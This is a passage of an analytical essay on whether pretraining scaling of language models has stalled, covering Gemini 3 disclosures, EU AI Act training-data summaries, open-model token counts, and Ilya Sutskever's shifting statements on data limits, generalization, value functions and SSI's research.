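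Google's few disclosures are consistent with this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a new model rather than a modification of an earlier one. It lists changes in architecture among the causes of the model's better performance but does not quantify their contribution. The pretraining data included text, code, images, audio and video, and the training set also included synthetic data. The model's knowledge ends in January 2025, a month after Sutskever's talk, so another year of new web pages cannot explain the gain. According to TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, Borgeaud said in the interview that "we're really building a system at this point", meaning the neural network and everything around it.

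The architecture may also help explain why a company with Google's access to data would feel short of it. Gemini 3 Pro is a sparse mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters on each token. Training compute depends on those active parameters, while the model can store what it learns in all of them. *How to update if pre-training is dead* suggests that a model that activates one parameter in 32 might need about 240 training tokens per active parameter, six times the 40 it assumes for an ordinary model. At a given compute, the text needed grows with the square root of this ratio, so the sixfold increase calls for about 2.4 times as much text. At 3 × 10^26 FLOP, that means about 110 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion. (The earlier figure of 32 trillion assumes the usual 20 tokens per parameter.) Training sets were growing about 2.4-fold a year, so switching to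 such a design would bring a shortage forward by about a year. The figure of 240 is a guess, but most large models now use this design, and any increase in the ratio raises the amount of text needed.

Gemini 3's size remains unknown. Kellogg collected the outside evidence, including a second-hand report that Google's major version numbers mark tenfold increases in scale. The evidence also includes a correlation: among models whose size is public, those with more parameters tend to answer more factual questions correctly, and Gemini 3 did very well on such questions. One person he quotes estimated that the model had 7.5 trillion parameters. Within a day the estimate fell to about 5 trillion, because it had assumed that Google's chips could store numbers in a more compact format than the evidence supported. The estimate is too uncertain to support much of an argument.

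Google then built on the same base for months. The model card for the next version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, refers readers to the earlier card for architecture and training data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), updated that July, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and several others as derived from Gemini 3 Pro. Google does not explain what it changed between them, and it may have continued pretraining in some cases. Most likely, pretraining now delivers a large improvement every year or so, and post-training accounts for most of the releases in between.

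### The models of 2026

The EU's AI Act has led to slightly more disclosure by requiring companies that sell general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on a standard form. Companies report the amount of text in one of three bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The form has no field for training compute.

In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard compared the early filings and found that the top band, more than 10 trillion tokens, gives readers very little information. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all fall in this band, and so does SmolLM3, an open model from Hugging Face with only 3 billion parameters. At 10 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 would have been trained on more than 3,300 tokens per parameter and used about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a small fraction of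 any estimate for the leading models. Maynard notes that 12 trillion tokens and 50 trillion tokens are reported identically on the form. Under the compute-optimal rule, training runs on those two amounts would differ 17-fold in compute.

By late 2026 far more companies had filed. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found 80 summaries, including those for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos Preview and DeepSeek-V4. It grades each one for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, and Claude Mythos Preview got a C and a D+. Small European developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative earned A's. The list has no entry for Google's Gemini 4.

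No developer has published a training-compute figure for Claude Mythos, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. Outsiders can try to infer one from prices, speeds and test scores, but that kind of evidence proved unreliable for Gemini 3. The public evidence is therefore not enough to tell whether the best models of 2026 rest on larger pretraining runs than GPT-4.5.

| Model | Disclosed by the developer | Estimated by outsiders |
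|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | One order of magnitude up in compute and efficiency | 3–6 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining |
| GPT-5 (2025) | No compute or token figure | Less training compute than GPT-4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | New base model, over 10 trillion text tokens | 5 to 7.5 trillion parameters, on weak evidence |
| GPT-5.5 | Over 10 trillion text tokens | No dependable figure |
| Claude Mythos, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 (2026) | No compute figure | No dependable figure |

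Developers of open models disclose more, and their token counts have barely grown. Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for R1's base model, and the outside estimate for Kimi K2, a large 2025 open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is about 15 trillion. In 2026 Arcee reported 17 trillion for Trinity Large, about 7 trillion of which seem to have been synthetic, and SKT reported 8.2 trillion for A.X K2. If the largest disclosed training set had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's, it would have held nearly 70 trillion tokens by the beginning of 2026.

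The token counts cannot show which of two explanations for the plateau is right. The more obvious one is that open developers ran out of text worth adding, which fits the earlier estimate of 13 to 52 trillion usable tokens in Common Crawl, on which most of them depend. Limited budgets explain the plateau about as well. Kimi K2 used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for the largest Llama 3, and a company with that budget has little use for 70 trillion tokens. A sparse model like Kimi K2 has already been trained on several hundred tokens per active parameter. The counts are not evidence about Google or OpenAI, which have more compute and, in Google's case, much wider access to data, including the unused video that Dean mentioned.

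### Why overall scores cannot settle the question

Model capability kept rising, but a chart of that rise doesn't show whether pretraining mattered. Such charts usually combine scores on many tests into one number, which doesn't depend on how the developer achieved them. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and another with $20 million reach the same overall performance, so an index would put both at the same point.

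The choice of tests also affects whether pretraining or RL looks like the better investment. GPT-4.5 was stronger in factual knowledge and o3-mini in mathematics. Averaging their scores on SimpleQA and the AIME would give GPT-4.5 about 50 and o3-mini about 51. Adding a second mathematics test would make RL look much better, and adding a second knowledge test would do the same for pretraining.

Even better data might not show what share of progress comes from pretraining. Chen told Kantrowitz that "you need knowledge to build reasoning on top of", and OpenAI expected the two kinds of scaling to complement each other. If they do, the benefit of one depends on how much a developer has done of the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a larger pretraining run alone adds 10 points to a score, RL alone adds 30, and both together add 50. The extra 10 points come from combining the two, so there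 is no single correct way to divide the gain between them. It still makes sense to ask how much worse a given model would be with a smaller pretraining run.

Few studies try to isolate the effect of pretraining. One of them, tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, uses Meta's Llama 3 models as a natural experiment. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Training methods can't have improved much in that time, so differences between the models should mostly reflect pretraining compute. The analysis fits a trend relating compute to benchmark scores across the eight models, then uses it to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, assuming OpenAI used ten times the compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the predicted trend.

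This is the best public evidence against a strong version of reading (c), in which larger runs had stopped producing gains by early 2025. However, the tenfold figure is an assumption about an undisclosed quantity, and the relation comes from one company's models. OpenAI also had two more years of research behind it when it trained GPT-4.5. Better methods should have lifted the model above a trend based on compute alone, which makes a result close to the line less impressive.

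tmychow's explanation for the smaller models of 2025 is that researchers had found ways to get better performance for far less money elsewhere in training. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion about GPT-5 by a different route. On both accounts pretraining still worked, and lost its place for a time because something cheaper worked better.

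## From an "age of scaling" to an "age of research"

Sutskever next discussed the subject at length in the interview Patel published on 25 November 2025. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5, probably with less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Google had just credited Gemini 3 partly to better pretraining. Sutskever still held that data is finite, but his main complaint was now about how models learn, and it would apply even if developers had unlimited text.

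### Three periods with movable dates

Sutskever divided the field's recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research that was just beginning. He said the dates were approximate. In the first period, people tinkered and hoped for interesting results. The scaling laws and GPT-3 then gave them a recipe, in which increasing compute, data and network size together reliably produced a better model. He thought the word "scaling" itself influenced the field, because it described what to do.

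The recipe worked so well, he said, that everyone started doing the same thing, which left the industry with more companies than ideas. He argued that testing a new idea takes some compute, but far less than the largest runs. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped create, was trained on two GPUs. By his account, no experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he guessed would equal about two of today's.

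Patel pointed out that the transformer did not become standard immediately. People built on it because it kept working with more and more compute, so a company with fifty ideas and limited compute might not be able to tell which one is the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history but said SSI had enough compute to convince itself and everyone else that its approach was right. That claim is hard to judge without knowing the approach.

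A year earlier he had dated the periods differently. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), a Reuters report from November 2024, quoted him as saying that the 2010s were "the age of scaling" and that the field was now back in an "age of wonder and discovery". In 2025 he assigned most of that same decade to research instead. The 2024 dating has some support, since his own 2014 talk concluded that a very big network trained on a very big dataset guarantees success, and the compute used in experiments grew throughout the decade. However, the 2025 dating fits the published record better, because nobody could predict how much a larger language model would gain until Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law in 2020.

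Sutskever also moved the end of the scaling period. In 2024 he described it as already over, and in 2025 he put its end in 2025. These dates loosely mark a change of emphasis, not the point at which scaling stopped working.

### A hundred times more compute

Sutskever said a hundredfold increase in scale would make things "different, for sure", but he did not think it would transform everything.

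OpenAI's engineers associate a hundredfold increase with one whole number in the GPT series, so he was in effect doubting that another step of that size would change as much as the earlier ones had. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the loss above the floor if text grows in proportion, and about a quarter if it does not. These figures don't settle whether he was right, because no formula relates a fall in loss to the abilities that come with it.

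Developers will also need years to run the experiment. If the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing fourfold a year, it will reach a hundred times its late-2025 level in early 2029. At 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales, it will take until late 2030. Sutskever gave no criterion for telling "different" from "transformed", so people could still disagree about the answer when the runs are finished.

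He then conceded that, judging by what people were saying on Twitter, the Gemini team might have found a way to get more out of pretraining. If so, pretraining can improve without a matching supply of new text, and the weakest step of his 2024 argument, that gains require compute and text to grow together, looks even weaker. He immediately repeated his old premise: "At some point though, pre-training will run out of data."

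At NeurIPS in December 2024 he said developers had already reached peak data, but in 2025 he again placed the shortage in the future, as he had in his 2023 interview. He did not say that he had changed his mind, and he may have been speaking loosely on either occasion. Taken literally, though, his 2025 wording no longer supports reading (b), that developers had reached the limit in 2024, and supports only the easiest part of reading (a).

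He mentioned several options for when the data runs out: a different recipe for pretraining, reinforcement learning, or "maybe something else". He was no longer enthusiastic about one candidate, self-play, in which copies of a model compete with each other. It had interested him as a way to create models using only compute, without data. But the competitive forms tried in the past develop only a narrow set of skills, such as negotiation and strategy. He thought self-play was now used in related methods, such as having one model look for mistakes in another's work.

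### Why models generalize worse than people

Sutskever said the most fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are worse at handling cases unlike those in their training data. He started from the puzzle that models do very well on hard tests but have had much less economic effect than their scores would suggest. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user points out the second. The two bugs can alternate indefinitely.

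He offered two explanations. The more whimsical, as he put it, was that RL makes models too single-minded. The other was that developers choose training tasks that resemble the published tests. Pretraining uses all the data, so nobody has to choose, but RL requires someone to decide which environments to build. Developers want good scores on release day, so they take inspiration from the tests, perhaps without meaning to. Patel remarked that the real reward hackers are then the human researchers. A model trained this way would do well on the tests and worse elsewhere, unless it generalized well.

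Sutskever illustrated poor generalization with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Asked which would have the better career, Patel chose the second, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every existing competition problem and generate variations on them.

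The example makes the idea clear but proves little. A student who excels after 100 hours is more talented almost by definition, so it describes the difference between good and poor generalization without explaining it. When Patel asked what the talented student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered that such people have "it", and that he had known one as an undergraduate.

DeepSeek's results are better evidence, because R1's large gains in contest mathematics mostly did not carry over to software projects, on which DeepSeek had done little RL. R1 was an early model, though, and developers have since trained heavily on software, which raises scores without showing whether the models generalize better.

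Patel suggested that pretraining might itself supply the 10,000 hours of practice, because that practice is already somewhere in the text. Sutskever did not think pretraining had a human equivalent. He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply and does not make the mistakes models make.

One possible reply is that evolution did the pretraining. Sutskever granted that people may see and move so well because their ancestors needed to for hundreds of millions of years, and that this could also explain why a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. He did not think it could explain mathematics and programming, which are far too recent. If people also learn those reliably from few examples, it is more likely that they have a better general method of learning.

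This is the best argument in the interview, but mathematics might rely on older abilities, such as language and spatial reasoning, which evolution did have time to shape. Sutskever himself said that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think. If so, humans would still show that this kind of learning is possible, but reproducing it could take much more computing power.

Patel split the claim into two questions: why models need so much more data than people, and why they are so much harder to teach. A mentor can teach a young researcher by showing them work and talking it over, without writing a scoring rule for every lesson. Sutskever's 2024 argument concerned only the amount of data.

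The bottleneck had therefore moved from the supply of text to the method of learning. Under the 2024 argument, a second internet would have solved the problem for a while, but under the 2025 argument it would help much less, because a model trained on both would still fail in situations unlike either. The new argument also explains the old one, since text runs short only because models need so much of it. Sutskever had come close to this point in 2023 with his example of the calculus student, but he treated it as a side issue.

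### Scoring an attempt before it ends

The only technical remedy Sutskever discussed in any detail was the value function, which estimates partway through a task how well the attempt is going. As he described RL, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something has gone wrong before the game ends.

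Suppose V is the estimated chance that an attempt will succeed. When the attempt is over, V is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A training program can then score any stretch of the work as

score = V(end of the stretch) − V(start of the stretch)

The table applies this to a hypothetical example in which a model spends a thousand steps on a bad approach to a math problem, then finds a good one and gets the right answer.

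| Stretch of work | V at the start | V at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand steps on an approach that leads nowhere | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Change to a better approach | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.5 |
| Completion of the solution | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.4 |

DeepSeek's method for R1-Zero would have rewarded every token of this attempt, including the thousand wasted steps, because the final answer was right. With a value function, the program discourages the wasted steps and rewards the change of approach.

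The three scores add up to 0.5, the final result minus the first estimate, and the total would be the same however finely the developer divided the attempt. The value function only changes how credit is divided among the steps. Ordinary RL also discourages bad approaches eventually, because they appear more often in failed attempts. This fits Sutskever's remark that anything a developer can do with a value function is possible without one, "just more slowly". A value function would help most with the long agent tasks that worried Ord, where a million tokens may receive a single score.

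Training a good value function is hard. Patel recalled DeepSeek's point that a model can reach a partial solution in so many ways that it may be difficult to learn which ones are promising. Sutskever expressed confidence but did not answer the objection. He said it showed a "lack of faith in deep learning", and that he fully expected developers to use value functions in future if they were not already doing so.

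Sutskever thought people have a very robust value function. Teenage drivers, for example, can tell how badly they are driving without an instructor to score them. He thought emotions may help to supply this function, and remembered reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man stayed articulate and did fine on tests, but took hours to choose socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever was unsure whether a model could acquire something similar from pretraining, and he did not present the value function as a solution to poor generalization. When Patel asked how developers should change their training to get human-like learning, he said he had many opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them.

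### "Some distance and then peter out"

In a passage about AI safety, he said he expected existing methods to "go some distance and then peter out". In the next sentence he said that they would continue to improve but would not be "it", meaning the kind of system he had in mind. These two statements are in tension, since a method that peters out does not normally keep improving.

He had in mind a system that learns as well as a person does. He thought the terms "AGI" and "pre-training" had misled the field by suggesting that a finished model should already be able to do everything. By that standard a human is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn on the job. His version of superintelligence resembles a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Asked when such a learner would exist, he said "like 5 to 20" years, or between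 late 2030 and late 2045.

Patel asked what it would look like if other companies' methods stalled. Sutskever expected the companies to look very similar and to earn "stupendous" revenue, though perhaps not profits, because they would struggle to differentiate themselves. High revenue at OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore not count against his view.

Three days after the interview, Sutskever posted a clarification on X. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports it as walking back his comments about the end of scaling. According to that report, he wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. It is fair to say he walked back the phrase "peter out", though he had already said in the interview that models would continue to improve.

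The table compares the four statements.

| Occasion | The period that is ending | The limit | What current methods can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, November 2024 | An "age of scaling" in the 2010s | Gains from pretraining have plateaued | Scaling matters more than ever, if applied to the right thing |
| NeurIPS, December 2024 | The "age of pre-training" | There is only one internet | Existing data will still take models quite far |
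| Patel's interview, 25 November 2025 | An age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 | Models generalize much worse than people, and data is finite | Go "some distance and then peter out", while still improving |
| X, 28 November 2025 | None named | "Something important" will be missing | Keep improving without a stall |

Hu and Tong reported that models had used up the easily accessible data, but they offered this as their own explanation for delays at the laboratories. The remarks they attribute to Sutskever do not mention data. Of the four statements, only the one at NeurIPS treats the supply of text as the main limit.

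The statements also became harder to refute. Outsiders could in principle measure a plateau in pretraining gains or an end to new text, but almost any result is compatible with the later claim of steady improvement that leaves out something unnamed. So the most useful part of the later version is the forecast of 5 to 20 years. Sutskever would clearly have been wrong if a developer scaled up today's methods and, before 2030, built a system that learns new jobs as readily as a person.

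### Whether scaling reinforcement learning is still scaling

One objection to the phrase "age of research" is that companies never stopped scaling and only changed what they scaled. Sutskever largely agreed, telling Patel that the field had already gone from scaling pretraining to scaling RL. But he would not call the new activity scaling, because the question had become whether developers were using their compute in the most productive way.

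Others had used the word without hesitation a year before. Hu and Tong reported that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, spoke in late 2024 of a "second scaling law" for inference. They also quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, as saying that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. The poker result does not transfer directly to language models, and Huang sells the chips that inference needs. But developers later used far more compute on both RL and longer answers, much as the reply suggests.

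The disagreement is partly about words. Sutskever himself says pretraining began as a discovery that companies then scaled up for five years. RL on language models has followed the same course since o1, with xAI increasing its RL compute more than tenfold within months. By that pattern, 2025 looks like the start of another scaling period after a year or so of research.

The larger question is how long the new recipe will keep producing gains. Ord's estimates suggest that RL needs far larger increases in compute than pretraining did for the same gain, and Sutskever similarly said that long attempts give "a relatively small amount of learning per rollout". If they are right, companies will soon need a more efficient method, and Sutskever's description of the period will look more accurate than it did in 2025. If better algorithms and tasks keep reducing the compute needed for each gain, as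 Epoch AI thinks possible, companies can go on scaling RL for longer.

### Progress in 2026

Models kept improving in the year after the interview. In November 2026 Zvi's weekly survey of AI news, *AI #195*, listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and described capabilities as "advancing scary fast". Two months earlier, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). Brockman was presenting a product and worded his claim cautiously, but it still differs sharply from Sutskever's view that nobody yet knows how to build the important thing.

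OpenAI also went back to perplexity, a measure from the scaling-law years. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published in late November 2026, called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". It reported the models' progress on this measure over time and proposed using it, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for shared safety thresholds. Zvi explains in *AI #197* that the record covers OpenAI's base models. Perplexity is a direct function of the loss, so OpenAI evidently thinks the quality of pretraining is still a good indicator of what its models can do. That counts against reading (c), though falling perplexity would not show whether the cause was more compute, more text or better methods. Perplexity on text is also only loosely related to the kind of generalization Sutskever meant.

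All this is strong evidence against the idea that current methods were about to stall, but weak evidence against Sutskever's clarification on X, in which he predicted continued improvement. Zvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model that November, had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and he kept using an Anthropic model for most purposes. This is one user's early impression, but it fits the gap between test results and practical value that Sutskever raised as a puzzle at the start of the interview.

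A slowdown would not have settled the question either. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If laboratories hold models back for such reasons, their pace no longer shows how much the methods can achieve.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, disagrees most sharply with the 5-to-20-year forecast. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a lecture series in which he speaks only for himself, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of agents better than the best people at almost everything. His view does not necessarily contradict Sutskever's claim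 that a new idea is needed, because AI systems might find that idea. The age of research could then be short, and models developed during the age of scaling could do most of the research.

Sutskever gave a reason to doubt this in the interview. He said that copies of one researcher soon yield diminishing returns because progress needs people who think differently, and that pretrained models are much alike because they learn from the same data. He thought that RL was starting to make them differ, and that agents competing on a problem might have an incentive to try different approaches. Neither he nor Christiano can point to a decisive experiment, but progress in automated research over the next few years should provide evidence for one view over the other well before 2045.

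### A founder's stake in the argument

Sutskever runs a company that competes with much richer laboratories by pursuing different ideas, and his thesis makes that company look like a good investment. If enormous computers matter less than ideas, SSI's smaller budget matters less too. He argued that rivals spend much of their compute on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects, so SSI's disadvantage in research compute is smaller than it seems. Patel replied that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments alone, up to twice the $3 billion SSI had raised since its founding.

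Sutskever has an interest in the thesis, but that does not make it false, and his critics have interests as well. OpenAI and Google need investors to believe that larger computers will bring better models. Sutskever also gave up something for his position. He says he turned down an offer from Meta to buy SSI while SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. His co-founder, who had been SSI's chief executive, left for Meta, and Sutskever described him as the only person from SSI to do so.

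His secrecy is a more serious problem. He claims to know of a machine learning principle behind human learning but has published no paper, benchmark or demonstration that would let others test the claim. He said only that not all ideas in the field can be discussed freely any more. A commercial laboratory has an understandable reason for secrecy, and he expected even a successful product to show competitors only that "something different is possible", leaving them to work out how. Until then, people can assess his diagnosis from public models but have to take his proposed solution on trust.

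### What SSI and other research-first companies have shown

SSI's most concrete public news since the interview is a partnership with NVIDIA. NVIDIA (2026) announced on 27 July that it had invested in SSI and would give it access to its new Vera Rubin systems, increasing SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. Sutskever said in the announcement that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". NVIDIA said it had obtained rare access to that research before entering the partnership.

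The announcement includes no research results. NVIDIA has presumably seen something it liked, and its expert staff are better placed to judge than most investors. NVIDIA also stands to sell a great many chips to SSI. Huang praised Sutskever's past breakthroughs and said he was excited to see what new ones SSI "will discover", but he did not claim that it had already made one.

SSI's purchase of ten times as much compute is largely consistent with Sutskever's "age of research". He told Reuters in 2024 that "scaling the right thing" mattered more than ever, and in the interview he said that the best possible system benefits from much more compute even if the original idea does not. The purchase shows that he never forecast that large computers would become unnecessary. It also suggests that SSI has moved from looking for an idea to scaling one up, although nobody outside the company can tell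 how good the idea is.

Little is known about its content. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, a Russian-language report, quotes Sutskever as saying that the work concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions. This is consistent with the interview, where he said his taste in research comes from thinking correctly about how people are. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) noted on the day of the NVIDIA deal that SSI had no product and had given no public demonstration in two years. A month later, 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a Chinese news report, said that SSI had published no research either.

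In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, expected the company to launch its first model within days. It also reported speculation that the model could update its own parameters while reading, and so keep what it learned after a conversation ended. That would be a step toward the learner Sutskever described to Patel, and a release would fit his remark that he had come to attach more importance to showing AI to the public early. SSI did not confirm any of this, and there had been no confirmed release by October.

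SSI belongs to a group of research-first companies that journalists call neolabs. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 such companies, founded over two years, which had raised a total of $23 billion. Fewer than 35%, or at most ten, had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code. SSI accounted for $8 billion of reported funding, including $5 billion from NVIDIA. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has released Tinker, a platform for customizing models. It has also sought scale through an agreement, announced by NVIDIA, for at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems.

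These figures show that investors take the "age of research" seriously, but not that it has produced a better way to train models. Two years is a short time for research that Sutskever expected to take at least five.
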